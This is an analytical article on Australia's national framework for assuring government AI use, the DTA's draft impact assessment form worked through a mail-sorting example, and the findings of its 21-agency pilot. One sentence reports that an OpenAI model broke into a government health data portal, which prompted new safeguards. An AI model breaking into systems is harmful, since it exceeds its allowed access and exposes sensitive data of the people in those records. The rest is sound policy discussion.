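# Lucy Poole and the assurance of AI in Australian government: the national framework and the DTA's pilot

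## What the national framework asks of Australian governments

Lucy Poole, a senior Australian public servant, co-chaired the working group behind the national framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government. Australia's federal, state and territory governments agreed to the framework on 21 June 2024. Poole works at the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA), which advises the federal government on digital strategies, policies and standards, including those for investing in and buying technology. When the framework was agreed, she was General Manager of the agency's Strategy, Planning and Performance Division. She had become a Deputy Chief Executive Officer by 30 July 2025, the date of the DTA's *Organisational structure* (2025), and the DTA's *Organisational structure* (2026) places its AI Branch under her. According to IPAA ACT's *Lucy Poole*, a profile from the Canberra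 branch of the Institute of Public Administration Australia, she also managed the agency's work on policies and assurance frameworks for generative AI, and had earlier held executive posts at the Australian Public Service Commission and in the prime minister's department.

Assurance means checking that an AI system does what it should and that someone is managing its risks, and showing this with evidence. An agency that runs a safe system but cannot demonstrate its safety to others has not provided assurance. The Australian Government's *National framework for the assurance of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) treats the use case as the thing to assess, meaning one application of AI to one task. The same language model might be harmless for tidying up meeting notes and dangerous for screening benefit claims.

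Ministers wanted a framework because they thought public distrust was an obstacle to using AI at all. A 2023 report by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had found that trust in AI was low, and that governments would need to build it before they could adopt the technology widely. Australians had a recent reason to be wary. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, noted that a royal commission had cited Robodebt, an automated scheme that raised unlawful debts against welfare recipients, as a warning about automation and AI. In the ministers' joint release, *National Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Gallagher, Husic and Dib, 2024), finance minister Katy Gallagher called community trust crucial to bringing AI into public services, and industry minister Ed Husic argued that governments of every size would need AI to work faster. The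 framework was therefore meant from the start both to restrain the use of AI and to make more of it acceptable.

### How the governments wrote it

The Data and Digital Ministers Meeting (2023), a forum of ministers from all nine Australian governments, agreed on 23 June 2023 to work towards a nationally consistent approach. On 29 September, the ministers added principles that committed each government to collaborate, align its approach with the others and keep improving it (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2023). They approved an initial framework on 23 February 2024 (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 2024) and released the final text in Darwin that June.

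The federal and New South Wales governments chaired the working group, which started from the state's 2022 AI Assurance Framework. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes that scheme in its guide, *NSW Government Artificial Intelligence Assurance Framework*. Every AI project in a state agency had to go through it, except those using widely available commercial products without customisation. Project teams answered questions about their project, and projects whose risks passed defined thresholds then had to undergo external review.

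Three days after the Darwin meeting, the Digital Transformation Agency (2024) published an account of the work. In it, Poole said that wherever people live or do business in Australia, their governments "are able to apply" assurance from an "even and consistent baseline". Gallagher made a larger claim, that people should be able to live anywhere in the country without anticipating "operational differences between governments' use of AI". The agency also promised "measurable confidence" that any government's adoption of AI fulfils the national ethics principles. The text of the framework best supports Poole's claim, which is about what governments can do.

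### Principles, practices and cornerstones

The framework builds on Australia's eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles. The industry department and Data61, the data science arm of the national science agency CSIRO, developed them in 2019 for the whole economy. The governments added practices under each principle, 27 in all, that turn a general aim into something an official could do.

| Principle | What it means for an AI system | Practices |
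|---|---|---|
| Human, societal and environmental wellbeing | It benefits people, society and the environment throughout its life | 1.1 document intentions; 1.2 consult stakeholders; 1.3 assess impact |
| Human-centred values | It respects human rights, diversity and personal autonomy | 2.1 comply with rights protections; 2.2 include diverse perspectives; 2.3 ensure digital inclusion |
| Fairness | It is inclusive and accessible and does not discriminate unfairly | 3.1 define fairness in context; 3.2 comply with anti-discrimination duties; 3.3 ensure quality of data and design |
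| Privacy protection and security | It upholds privacy rights and keeps data safe | 4.1 comply with privacy duties; 4.2 minimise and protect personal information; 4.3 secure systems and data |
| Reliability and safety | It works reliably for its intended purpose | 5.1 use appropriate datasets; 5.2 run pilots; 5.3 test and verify; 5.4 monitor and evaluate; 5.5 be prepared to disengage |
| Transparency and explainability | People can tell when AI significantly affects them or is dealing with them | 6.1 disclose the use of AI; 6.2 keep reliable records; 6.3 explain clearly; 6.4 support frontline staff |
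| Contestability | People whom it significantly affects can challenge its use or results in good time | 7.1 understand legal obligations; 7.2 communicate rights clearly |
| Accountability | Identifiable people answer for its results, and humans can oversee it | 8.1 set clear roles; 8.2 train staff; 8.3 embed a positive risk culture; 8.4 avoid overreliance |

Under practice 1.1, governments should write down the use case's purpose, objectives and expected outcomes for people, society and the environment before choosing a product. They should also document the risks and consider whether there is a clear public benefit, what non-AI alternatives exist and whether AI is preferable to them. A team may find through this assessment that it has no reason to proceed.

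Under practice 5.5, governments should be ready to disengage an AI system quickly and safely when they find a problem they cannot resolve, such as a data breach or unauthorised access. They should plan for such cases in their business continuity and security arrangements. An agency can only switch a system off safely if it has kept another way of doing the work.

Under practice 6.1, on disclosure, governments should tell users, and anyone else the system may affect, that they are using AI. They should also keep a register of when they use it, for what purpose and with what limitations. The framework does not call for governments to publish the register in this practice, so a government could follow the practice by keeping one that only officials see.

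Under practice 6.3, on transparency, governments should explain clearly and simply how a system reaches an outcome, including its inputs, the results of testing and the role of human oversight. When a system can't be explained in much detail, as is the case with many modern ones, governments should weigh its benefits against its opacity. If they go ahead, they should record their reasons and supervise the system more closely. The framework is stricter about administrative decisions, such as whether to grant a payment. These decisions should be explainable, and a human should be accountable for them.

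All this depends on officials noticing that they are dealing with AI. The framework uses the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which covers machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. It also gives staff simpler signs to look for. Assurance may apply when the project team identifies AI in the product, when a vendor describes the product as using AI, or when users or the public believe that it does, so public belief alone can be enough to start the process.

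Five "cornerstones" sit alongside the practices and concern the organisation around the system.

- **Governance.** Agencies should adapt the decision-making structures they already have, with policy or business areas in the lead and technologists in support, so that leaders can see which uses of AI they answer for.
- **Data governance.** Datasets should be authenticated, reliable, accurate and representative, since the quality of a model's output depends on them.
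- **A risk-based approach.** Governments should assess each use case separately and review its risks whenever the system moves from one phase to the next: from design to validation, then to deployment, then to operation. Low-risk uses should carry little paperwork.
- **Standards.** Where practical, governments should align with published standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI within an organisation.
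- **Procurement.** Contracts may need to settle who is accountable, what information the buyer can see and how the vendor will prove that the system performs over its whole life.

The procurement cornerstone probably matters more than its place at the end of the list suggests. An agency that buys a "black box" model depends on the vendor for most of the evidence it needs for assurance. If the contract does not secure access to test results or help after an incident, the agency may not be able to get them later.

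### How much of it is binding

Judging by its verbs, the national framework asks little of Australian governments. Of its 27 practices, 22 begin with "Governments should". Four begin with "Governments will", and these cover human rights protections, anti-discrimination rules, privacy obligations and the law on administrative decisions, all areas where governments already had to obey the law. Some of the drafting looks careless. Practices 4.3 and 6.2 use "should" even for complying with legislation on security and record-keeping, which is no more optional than privacy law. Any single word is weak evidence, but the overall pattern is clear enough.

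The exception is practice 8.4, under which governments remain responsible for everything their AI systems produce and "must" ensure that incorrect outputs are flagged and addressed. Taken literally, this is the most demanding line in the document, because an agency would need some way of knowing which outputs are wrong, and the text does not explain how. The procurement cornerstone also uses "must" in requiring governments to consider their contracts carefully and evaluate whether standard clauses cover the risks of AI.

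The governments most clearly held back from requiring outside scrutiny. For high-risk settings, they "should also consider oversight mechanisms", which can be external or internal review bodies, advisory bodies or risk committees. A government could consider all of these, set up none, and still comply with the framework. New South Wales had required external review above its risk thresholds since 2022. iTnews' *Data and Digital Ministers agree to national AI framework* pointed out at the time that the national framework did not make other governments do the same, and that Western Australia had become the second jurisdiction with AI-specific risk assessments only that March. The working group used the New South Wales scheme as its baseline but left out the part that made it compulsory. The framework also does not name a body to check whether governments follow it, or set a date by which they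 should have their own schemes.

The governments' reason, as the Digital Transformation Agency explained it, was that each has different responsibilities and delivers services in its own way, and that differences in population, geography and economy create different priorities. Each would therefore develop processes suited to its needs that "ultimately align" with the framework. This explanation has some merit, because privacy and human rights law differ from state to state, a small territory cannot staff the same review process as New South Wales, and a meeting of ministers cannot legislate for nine jurisdictions. These are reasons to let the form of an assessment vary, but they do not explain why the governments could not all promise to carry out some assessment of high-risk uses and have someone outside the project look at it.

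Binding rules might still have come from the mandatory guardrails that, according to the framework, the federal government was considering for organisations that design, develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings anywhere in the economy. Information Age gave healthcare, self-driving vehicles and software that predicts reoffending as examples of such settings. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the government proposed ten guardrails in September 2024, focused on testing, transparency and accountability. They did not become law. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws instead, as Reuters' *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* (2025) reported.

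The government has since changed course again. Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) describes a July 2026 speech in which Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced national AI standards, with legislation expected in early 2027. On 10 November, after an OpenAI model had broken into a government health data portal, Albanese promised a regulator and mandatory safeguards for companies that develop frontier AI, the most advanced models. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) lists independent evaluation of models, security controls and rapid reporting of incidents among the planned duties. These duties would not apply to a welfare agency that uses an ordinary model to sort claims, because it does not develop frontier AI. A framework to regulate automated decision-making by federal agencies, which the government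 included in a list of priorities released in July, is a closer fit, but Baker McKenzie describes it as still to be developed.

### What the states did with it

Australian governments have no common rule, so the steps an AI project must go through depend on which government runs it. Western Australia requires a self-assessment for any non-trivial system that uses AI or automated decision-making. Under version 2.0 of its scheme, published in April 2025 (WA Government, 2025), an agency executive approves the assessment and the agency submits it to a central office, which adds it to a state AI register. Teams repeat the assessment at set points from early design to after roll-out. A project goes to an advisory board if the risk remaining after safeguards is medium or higher, if it costs more than $5 million, if it draws on a particular state fund, or if it involves certain sensitive uses. The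 board has independent technical and ethical expertise, but its advice does not bind the agency, and the project can proceed while the board is still reviewing it.

New South Wales has moved further from trusting agencies to judge themselves. An earlier update, announced in the NSW Government's *New AI Framework upholds safe use of transformative technology*, sent higher-risk projects costing more than $5 million to an expert committee. In January 2026 the state replaced its assessment altogether. iTnews' *NSW gov to make AI risk assessments less "subjective"* reported that the state's Office for AI described the old self-assessments as "lengthy" and "subjective". Officials now fill in a spreadsheet that works out the risk level and the safeguards from their answers. For instance, a public-facing chatbot that collects sensitive personal information automatically counts as high-risk, which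 triggers privacy, security, legal and accessibility checks and a review by the state's AI Review Committee (separate from the federal committee of the same name).

The important change, described in Apolitical's *New South Wales AI Assessment Framework*, is that an agency can no longer finish the form and then decide for itself that nothing further is needed. The agency still supplies the answers, so a team that misunderstands its own system can end up with the wrong rating. The Office for AI claims that the new tool cuts assessment time from days to under 30 minutes. That figure is the Office's own, and a faster form is not necessarily more accurate.

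This history both supports and weakens the argument for flexibility. Had the ministers imposed the 2022 New South Wales questionnaire on every government, they would have spread a method that New South Wales itself abandoned less than four years later. But New South Wales fixed the method by making it more prescriptive, and kept it compulsory, unlike the national framework.

Australian governments have converged somewhat on the principles themselves. Gliddon (2026) reported in *NSW govt issues AI Operational Policy* that New South Wales dropped its separate AI ethics policy in August 2026 and told its agencies that they must adhere to Australia's AI Ethics Principles. The even baseline Poole described is most visible in these shared principles, which a state can make mandatory if it chooses. It is unclear whether the data and digital ministers will go further together. They made emerging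 technologies, including AI, a standing agenda item at their February meeting (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 27 February 2026), but the communiqué from their September meeting does not mention AI (Data and Digital Ministers Meeting, 4 September 2026). They may have discussed it without recording it.

The federal government also had to decide what its own agencies should do. In June 2024 it gave that job to the DTA, which committed to developing a federal assurance framework and piloting it before anyone had to use it.

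## How the draft impact assessment works

When the DTA took on that job, it already had a draft assessment form and guidance on filling it in. The AI in Government Taskforce, a temporary team that ran from September 2023 to June 2024, had developed both. According to the DTA's *Context, data and rationale*, the DTA and the industry department led the taskforce together, 12 federal agencies lent it staff, and interested agencies commented over several rounds.

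The Pilot Australian Government AI assurance framework is a form with 11 sections that an agency fills in for one use case at a time. The taskforce turned the AI Ethics Principles into questions by giving each principle its own section. Section 2 covers wellbeing, and sections 4 to 10 cover the other seven. The fairness section in the text the Digital Transformation Agency published, for example, has two questions: whether the agency has a clear definition of a fair outcome for this use of AI, and whether it can measure how fair the outcomes are.

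Agencies tried the draft tool voluntarily. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *DTA pilots new AI assurance framework* (October 2024), Poole called the guidance "iterative", meaning that the DTA would change it as the public service's use of AI changed, and said the draft was not a final government position. She also said the federal AI policy, which had taken effect that September, aimed to set baseline requirements while "removing barriers to adoption". That aim helps to explain why the draft tool lets low-risk projects end the assessment early.

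### Which uses need an assessment

Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Pilot Australian Government artificial intelligence (AI) assurance framework* (2024), a use case needs an assessment once it has moved past early experimentation and meets any one of five conditions:

- it will cost more than $10 million over its whole life
- it could do more than insignificant harm
- it will materially influence decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment
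- it might deal directly with the public, or produce material that nobody checks before publication
- the DTA decides that it should be covered.

An imaginary federal agency, for example, receives 50,000 letters and emails a year. Staff read them in order of arrival, so an urgent one can wait three weeks. The agency wants a language model to label each message "urgent", "soon" or "routine" so that staff can read the urgent ones first. The tool is cheap and never writes to anyone, but it still requires an assessment because someone facing eviction could come to harm if it labels their letter "routine".

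The team could still try the model on invented letters without an assessment. An experiment is exempt only if it does not commit the agency to a design or to significant spending, put anyone at risk, add privacy or security risks, or feed into services or decisions. Using real letters would probably add a privacy risk, and if staff acted on the model's labels, the trial would certainly not be exempt because it would feed into a service.

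### Sections 1 and 2: what the system is for

The agency names an official as assessment contact officer to run the process, and an executive sponsor signs off on the early result. In section 1, the officer describes the use case in no more than 200 words, identifies the type of AI, and records which of six stages the use case has reached, from early experimentation to retirement. The officer also sets the date or milestone for the next review. Agencies must review an assessment when the system moves to a new stage or changes significantly.

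Section 2 is about whether the project has a good reason to exist. The officer defines the problem, explains how AI would address it, outlines alternatives without AI, identifies the people the system may affect, and sets out the expected benefits. In its guidance, the Digital Transformation Agency advises officers to describe the problem without mentioning AI. For the correspondence tool, the problem would be that urgent messages wait too long, not that the agency lacks a sorting model.

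Poole put particular weight on alternatives to AI. She explained that services without AI could be more cost-effective, secure or dependable, and that comparing them would help an agency decide whether to go ahead. For the correspondence team, obvious alternatives include a web form on which senders choose their reason for writing, a phone line for emergencies, or a rule that moves messages containing words like "eviction" to the front of the queue.

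The form only weakly enforces that comparison. The Digital Transformation Agency's *2. Purpose and expected benefits* requires officers only to "briefly outline" the alternatives in up to 100 words. Officers should compare AI with these options when they describe the benefits, but they need not show that AI is better. The assessment can end early based on the risk ratings alone, so a low-risk system that does its job worse than a web form could still proceed unless the executive sponsor objects.

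### Section 3: rating the risks

In section 3, the officer rates nine risks as low, medium or high. According to the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Threshold assessment*, these are the risks that the use of AI will:

- make government services less accessible or inclusive
- discriminate unfairly
- perpetuate stereotypes or demeaning portrayals
- harm people, organisations or the environment
- raise privacy concerns
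- raise security concerns because of the data it uses
- raise security concerns because of how the agency built or bought it
- influence decisions that affect people, organisations or the environment
- damage the government's reputation or public confidence in it.

For each risk, the officer judges how likely it is and how bad the consequences would be, then looks up the rating in a matrix. The percentages below come from the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk consequence rating advice*, which also describes the five levels of consequence for each risk.

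| Likelihood | Insignificant | Minor | Moderate | Major | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain (91% and above) | Medium | Medium | High | High | High |
| Likely (61–90%) | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Possible (31–60%) | Low | Medium | Medium | High | High |
| Unlikely (5–30%) | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| Rare (less than 5%) | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |

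On paper, the matrix is cautious. Only six of its 25 combinations of likelihood and consequence are rated low. A major or severe consequence is never rated low, however improbable, and neither is anything with a likelihood above 60%.

The caution depends on what the officer puts into it, however. Officers must rate each risk "accounting for any risk mitigations and treatments", including safeguards that the agency has planned but not yet built. The ratings in section 3 are therefore not ratings of inherent risk, the risk before any safeguard. (In its *Findings and recommendations*, the DTA later proposed rating inherent risk instead.)

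Suppose the correspondence team's main planned safeguard is to have a staff member skim the messages labelled "routine" each day and pull out any that look urgent. Three of the nine ratings might go as follows.

The accessibility risk is that the model may handle letters from people who write little English less well than fluent ones, and so leave those people waiting. Without the daily skim, this could create considerable difficulties for a modest number of people and fall hardest on certain groups, which matches the DTA's description of a moderate consequence. If the team thinks this is possible, the rating is medium. With the skim, delays would be short and staff would correct them, so the consequence drops to minor. If the team also thinks the problem is now unlikely, the rating falls to low, even though no one has tried the skim yet.

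**Privacy.** The letters contain details of people's health and finances. The team plans to run the model on the agency's own servers and delete its working copies after a week. It judges that the worst plausible event is a breach of a moderate amount of sensitive data and puts the chance below 5%, so the rating is low. At 5%, the breach would count as unlikely instead of rare, and the rating would be medium. I doubt many teams could tell a 4% chance of a breach from a 6% one.

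**Harm to individuals.** Both the model and the skim could miss a letter from someone about to lose their home. The DTA describes a major consequence as significant public harm with distress and "potentially lasting damage", and a minor one as isolated incidents that affect the public mildly. Lasting damage to one person fits neither description well, because the scale combines how serious the harm is with how many people it affects. The DTA advises officers to choose the higher rating when unsure, so the consequence here is major, and the risk is medium even if the harm is rare.

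Likelihood is also hard to rate, because the DTA's percentages refer to the chance that something will happen in "the foreseeable future", without fixing a period. Suppose that 500 messages a year are truly urgent and that each has a one in 1,000 chance of slipping past both the model and the skim, with lasting harm to the sender. An official could defend rating this risk as medium or high. Major harm is rare for any single message, which gives a medium rating, but the chance of at least one such case in a year is about 39% if the misses are independent. That counts as possible on the likelihood scale and raises the rating to high.

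The eighth risk, that the AI will influence decisions, has a similar problem. A sorting tool is meant to influence what staff do next, so a literal reader would call this almost certain and could never rate the risk low. The DTA describes the consequences as the damage caused by bad decisions, so officers should probably rate the likelihood of that damage instead.

### What happens after the ratings

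The medium rating for harm means the correspondence team cannot stop at section 3 with its current plan. The team can complete the remaining sections, abandon the project, or change the system or its safeguards until every risk is low.

The team might change the system by limiting the tool to messages sent through a general feedback form and having staff read everything about payments, housing or complaints without the model's help. The worst likely mistake would then be a late reply to a suggestion, which is a minor consequence. If that were unlikely and the other eight risks were also low, the contact officer could recommend ending the assessment. The project could proceed once the executive sponsor had reviewed the recommendation and agreed in writing. This would be a good result, because the rules would have led the agency to a narrower and safer use of AI.

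The team might instead keep the original system and argue that the skim makes the harm moderate and rare, which would also give a low rating. This is more worrying because the argument relies on staff skimming the messages properly every day, and the team would never reach section 5, which covers whether the agency has a plan to monitor the system. The main protection left would be the review when the tool moves to its next stage.

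### Sections 4 to 10: the principles as questions

If any risk stays at medium or high, the officer answers 23 more questions, nearly all with yes, no or not applicable and an explanation. The table gives a shortened version of one question from each section and the evidence the correspondence team would need to gather for the whole section.

| Section and principle | One of its questions | Evidence for the correspondence tool |
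|---|---|---|
| 4. Fairness | 4.2 Can you measure the fairness of outcomes? | A written definition of fairness, and a comparison of how often the tool misses urgent messages from different groups |
| 5. Reliability and safety | 5.7 Can people intervene, or safely disengage the system? | Reasons for choosing the data and model, test results or a test plan, plans for a pilot and for monitoring, and a way to return to reading messages in order of arrival |
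| 6. Privacy protection and security | 6.2 Has the use case had a privacy assessment? | That assessment, reasons for using the personal information, and security authorisation for the system |
| 7. Transparency and explainability | 7.4 Will people know that they are dealing with AI or relying on its output? | Notices to staff, records, consultation with affected groups, and a decision about what to publish |
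| 8. Contestability | 8.2 Can people challenge administrative actions that AI influenced? | A view on whether the labels influence such actions and, if so, a process for notice and review |
| 9. Accountability | 9.1 Who is responsible for using the output, monitoring performance and governing the data? | Named officials, preferably not one person in all three roles, and training for the staff who use the labels |
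| 10. Human-centred values | 10.2 Have you taken legal advice, or otherwise made sure that the use meets human rights obligations? | That advice or analysis, and a record of the different perspectives that shaped the tool |

Some of these demands conflict. The Digital Transformation Agency's *4. Fairness* distinguishes between treating similar individuals alike and achieving similar outcomes across groups. To check the correspondence tool for group fairness, the team would need to know which senders have a disability or speak little English, and the agency may hold no such data. Collecting it would make the privacy questions in section 6 harder to answer. Where data is limited, the DTA suggests qualitative methods, such as testing the system with diverse users or asking experts to review its output. The team could ask community organisations to write sample letters and see how the model labels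 them.

The reliability questions come closest to requiring proof that a system works. The Digital Transformation Agency's *5. Reliability and safety* recommends that agencies set acceptance criteria that are "specific, objective and verifiable", test the system against them and write up the results. The correspondence team might require that the model miss no more than one in 200 urgent messages in a set that experienced staff have already labelled. The DTA does not set such a figure, which is sensible because the form has to cover both chatbots and fraud detection. But an officer who has not started testing can describe a test plan instead, and can answer the question about a pilot by promising to run one. A completed form may therefore contain mostly plans, especially if the team fills it in at the design stage.

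Contestability may apply even to a tool that only sorts mail. The Digital Transformation Agency's *8. Contestability* counts failing to make a decision as an administrative action, and AI output that is likely to influence a decision as material influence. If a payment request goes unanswered past a deadline because of the tool's label, the agency using the tool arguably has to tell the sender that AI played a part and give them a way to challenge the result.

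### Section 11: the final reviews

Under question 11.1, a qualified legal adviser must state whether they are satisfied that the use case and its data meet legal requirements. The adviser on the correspondence tool would have to consider privacy and discrimination law, and probably archives law, since the Digital Transformation Agency warns that prompts and raw outputs may be official records that the agency using the tool has to keep. The agency using the tool must repeat the legal review if the use case changes significantly.

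The officer then prepares a summary table for 11.2, listing every medium or high risk and every question in sections 4 to 10 answered "no". A "no" does not stop the project. The Digital Transformation Agency encourages officers to propose a remedy for each one, but doesn't require them to rate the risk that remains. A team without a monitoring plan could answer "no" and submit the form without proposing a remedy.

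The agency's own governance body decides whether that is acceptable when it reviews the assessment under 11.3. The Digital Transformation Agency's *11. Internal review and next steps* lets it accept medium risks, recommend further safeguards, or recommend that the project not go ahead. For the correspondence tool, it might recommend a second daily skim. The residual risk of harm would still be at least medium, because a risk with a major consequence can't be rated lower, but the body could accept a medium risk. If the residual risk were high, the agency would have to consider under 11.4 whether an external review would help, but it could decide against one, accept the risk and switch the tool on.

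## What the trial with 21 agencies found and what was changed

From September to November 2024, staff at 21 federal agencies tried the draft tool on their own AI projects. All had volunteered, and four did not join until October. According to the Digital Transformation Agency, they ranged from very large operational agencies to small specialist ones. Some had run AI systems for a long time, while others had not yet introduced any. The Digital Transformation Agency described itself as a participant too, in a later statement about its own use of AI.

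The DTA interviewed participants in October and again between late November and January 2025. It also asked them to complete a survey after each assessment, and some agencies chose to share their draft assessments. The DTA wanted to learn whether the form was practical, clear and complete. It did not set out to evaluate the content of the assessments, so an agency's positive feedback does not show that it judged its project's risks correctly.

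### What the agencies reported

Participants reported 43 assessments: 22 ended at the threshold assessment, 14 were extended assessments, and seven were of unspecified type. Some participants took low-risk use cases through the later sections as an exercise, so an extended assessment did not always indicate a risky project. Only two use cases were rated high risk. The DTA's breakdown by agency adds up to 42 assessments rather than 43, and two agencies account for 13 of them.

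Sixteen of the 21 agencies submitted a total of 23 surveys, 13 about threshold assessments and ten about extended ones. Some agencies used a single survey to cover several similar assessments. The counts in this table are calculated from the DTA's percentages.

| What respondents reported | Share | Surveys |
|---|---|---|
| The process was useful for ensuring responsible use of AI (4 out of 5) | 57% | 13 of 23 |
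| The questions were clear or very clear | 70% | 16 of 23 |
| The guidance was helpful or very helpful | 87% | 20 of 23 |
| Filling in the form took up to five working days | 87% | 20 of 23 |
| The form helped find risks that existing processes would have missed | 65% | 15 of 23 |
| The form helped manage risks that existing processes would not have managed | 50% | 11 of 22 |
| The assessment led to changes in the project | 41% | 9 of 22 |
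| The person approving the assessment first asked for more information | 50% | 11 of 22 |
| The agency's existing governance was sufficient to oversee the use case | 68% | 15 of 22 |

The last four rows have a smaller base because the DTA's table of yes/no answers appears to cover 22 surveys, although the DTA labels it as covering all 23. The table gives 68% for the share of surveys in which the form helped find extra risks, while the DTA's chart for the same question gives 65%. Both figures correspond to 15 surveys, out of 22 and 23 respectively. The table also contains 50% results, which 23 surveys cannot produce, and every row fits 22. One respondent probably skipped these questions and the DTA left that survey out. The discrepancy doesn't change any conclusion, but a single survey moves these results by more than four percentage points.

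The 15 reports of extra risks are the most encouraging result. Only ten surveys were about extended assessments, so at least five of the 15 must have come from people who had completed just the threshold sections. Even a short form seems to have prompted some officials to think of new risks. At least eight respondents said both that their existing governance was sufficient and that the form had found risks their existing processes would have missed. These answers are compatible, because a committee may be able to oversee a chatbot but never have thought to ask whether it treats people fairly.

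These are still the respondents' own judgements, and the DTA did not check whether the extra risks were real or important. Fewer respondents said the form had helped them manage such risks. That share is more than half in the DTA's summary but exactly half in its table. Nobody gave the process the top mark for usefulness, and eight of the 23 gave it a neutral one.

The nine surveys that reported a changed project are arguably better evidence than any satisfaction score, because they concern something that happened outside the form. But the question was yes/no, so the answers don't show whether a notice was reworded or a system redesigned.

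The time estimates come mostly from the simpler assessments. About half the assessments involved one to four people, and these were mainly for low-risk uses that stopped at the threshold assessment. One assessment involved more than 20 officials, including privacy, legal, fraud and cyber security staff, and took over 20 working days. The DTA treats this as an outlier, which it was among the 23 surveys, but it may be closer to what a risky project needs. Almost half the respondents gave no duration for the overall process, so the pilot doesn't provide a good estimate of how long a complete assessment takes.

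### What the pilot could not show

None of the 14 extended assessments was finished by the end of the pilot. None passed the legal review, and although a few reached an internal governance body, none obtained its approval. Participants' comments on these last steps were therefore based mostly on reading them. The pilot also did not test reassessment, because no project changed enough in three months to trigger it.

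The DTA acknowledged these limits and gave likely reasons for them. Three months is short compared with the time agencies usually take to develop and approve a use of AI, and staff put more urgent work ahead of a voluntary exercise. Few of the agencies had AI in production.

More worryingly, officials may have rated some risky uses as low-risk because they didn't know enough about AI to see the danger. An official who overlooked a risk would have ended the assessment at section 3, and the project would have been counted among the 22 low-risk cases. The DTA lists this as a possible reason for the small number of extended assessments, but it also suggests that agencies were being cautious and starting with simple projects. Both explanations are plausible and fit the pilot's numbers. Experts would have had to rate a sample of the same projects independently to tell them apart.

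This matters for a decision the pilot was meant to inform. One of its objectives was to gather evidence on whether high-risk uses need central oversight, and the DTA concluded that it had found no strong evidence for this, given only two high-risk assessments. Two cases are far too few to count against central oversight either. (The government has since added a cross-agency AI Review Committee to its plans anyway.)

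When the Digital Transformation Agency (2025) released the pilot report on 17 November 2025, a year after the trial ended, Poole said the pilot "demonstrates the value of clear guidance and consistent standards" in helping agencies to use AI responsibly. The evidence for guidance is reasonably good, at least on what users want, since 20 of 23 respondents found it helpful and participants asked for more.

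The evidence for consistent standards is weaker, and "suggests" would have been a fairer verb than "demonstrates". Participants said that clear, common requirements would make them more confident about adopting AI, which shows demand. But officials using the same form rated risks very differently depending on their experience, so the form alone did not make assessments consistent. The DTA did not follow projects into operation to see if they caused fewer problems, so we mostly don't know whether the form led to more responsible use.

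### Rating risk before new safeguards

The report's four recommendations were to make assessments mandatory with some flexibility for agencies, improve the risk ratings, fix the legal review, and consult experts on further updates. The DTA published the revised tool on 1 December 2025, two weeks after the report. The first four of the tool's 12 sections form the threshold assessment.

The risk ratings needed the most work. The Digital Transformation Agency reported that respondents found them particularly challenging in 43% of surveys, and they drew more comments than any other part of the form. Participants observed that officers "don't know what they don't know". People with experience in risk management, data or IT generally understood the questions, while less experienced officers tended to underrate risks or miss them. The instruction to take planned safeguards into account made this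 worse, because officers had to judge both the risk and a safeguard that nobody had tried.

The revised tool has officers rate inherent and residual risk separately. In section 3, they rate inherent risk, which the Digital Transformation Agency's *3. Inherent risk assessment* defines as the risk with only "existing baseline or standard controls" in place, before new controls are added. In section 12, they rate residual risk, taking the new controls into account. The highest single rating in section 3 becomes the overall inherent rating, so a team cannot lower the result by averaging one serious risk with several trivial ones.

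Teams also have fewer ways to avoid the full assessment. Under the draft, they could adjust their safeguards until every risk was rated low. The Digital Transformation Agency's *4. Threshold assessment outcome* allows teams to change only the scope or function of the system.

For the correspondence tool, the daily skim of "routine" messages is a new safeguard, so it no longer lowers the ratings in section 3. If the skim would have caught nine in ten of the model's misses, then without it each of the 500 urgent messages has a one in 100 chance of slipping through with lasting harm to the sender. At least one such case a year is almost certain. Under the matrix in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Risk assessment for use of AI*, a major harm that is almost certain is a high risk, so the whole project is rated high risk.

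The team could still narrow the tool to messages from the general feedback form, which is a change of scope and probably the best outcome. It could also try to get around the rule by describing the skim as part of how the system functions or, if the agency already checks its mail queues every day, as a standard control. Either argument would bring planned human checking back into the inherent rating, so how well the new rule works will depend on whether approving officers notice such arguments.

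The ratings remain subjective after the move to inherent risk. After the pilot, the Digital Transformation Agency considered a checklist of features that would automatically lift a project above low risk. The chapter on rating risks in its *Guidance for the artificial intelligence impact assessment tool* (2025) contains no such checklist. Elsewhere, the guidance lists areas that need particular care, such as recruitment, law enforcement and health, but describes uses in them as "not automatically high-risk". New South Wales, which had the same complaint about its old form, did adopt automatic ratings, iTnews reported.

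The DTA also kept the draft's descriptions of harm to individuals, so lasting damage to one person is still hard to place on the scale. It kept the advice to consult experts and to choose the higher rating when in doubt.

The Digital Transformation Agency now expects low-risk projects, which stop at the threshold, to have appropriate plans for monitoring and evaluation when they go ahead. The draft covered monitoring only in its later sections.

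The revised tool is looser at the end of the process. The draft sent every completed full assessment to an internal governance body. The Digital Transformation Agency's *12. Use case review and next steps* reserves that review for use cases with a high inherent risk rating, and agencies need only consider extra governance for medium ones. The revised tool also drops the draft's question about external review. In the draft's final risk table, officers had to list every "no" answer and any risk they found along the way, but the new instructions cover only the risks rated medium or high in section 3. More projects will probably enter the full assessment, but a medium-risk one may finish it without anyone senior outside the project examining the result. The pilot provides little support for this change because hardly any assessments reached a governance body.

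### Legal review

Legal review was the other main obstacle. Legal teams wanted to know exactly which aspects of a project they were supposed to approve. They usually needed at least several weeks to give advice, and some agencies would have had to pay outside lawyers. It's not surprising, then, that no agency completed legal review during the three-month trial.

The revised tool no longer requires a statement from a legal adviser, as the draft did. Officers identify the laws and binding policies specific to their agency that affect the project, then record whether the agency has sought or obtained legal advice. If it has, they note only the subject, such as privacy compliance. They can apparently record that no advice was sought, even for a high-risk use. The DTA does advise officers to involve their legal area early if they are uncertain, and says that agencies should obtain legal advice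 before using AI to automate administrative decisions under an Act.

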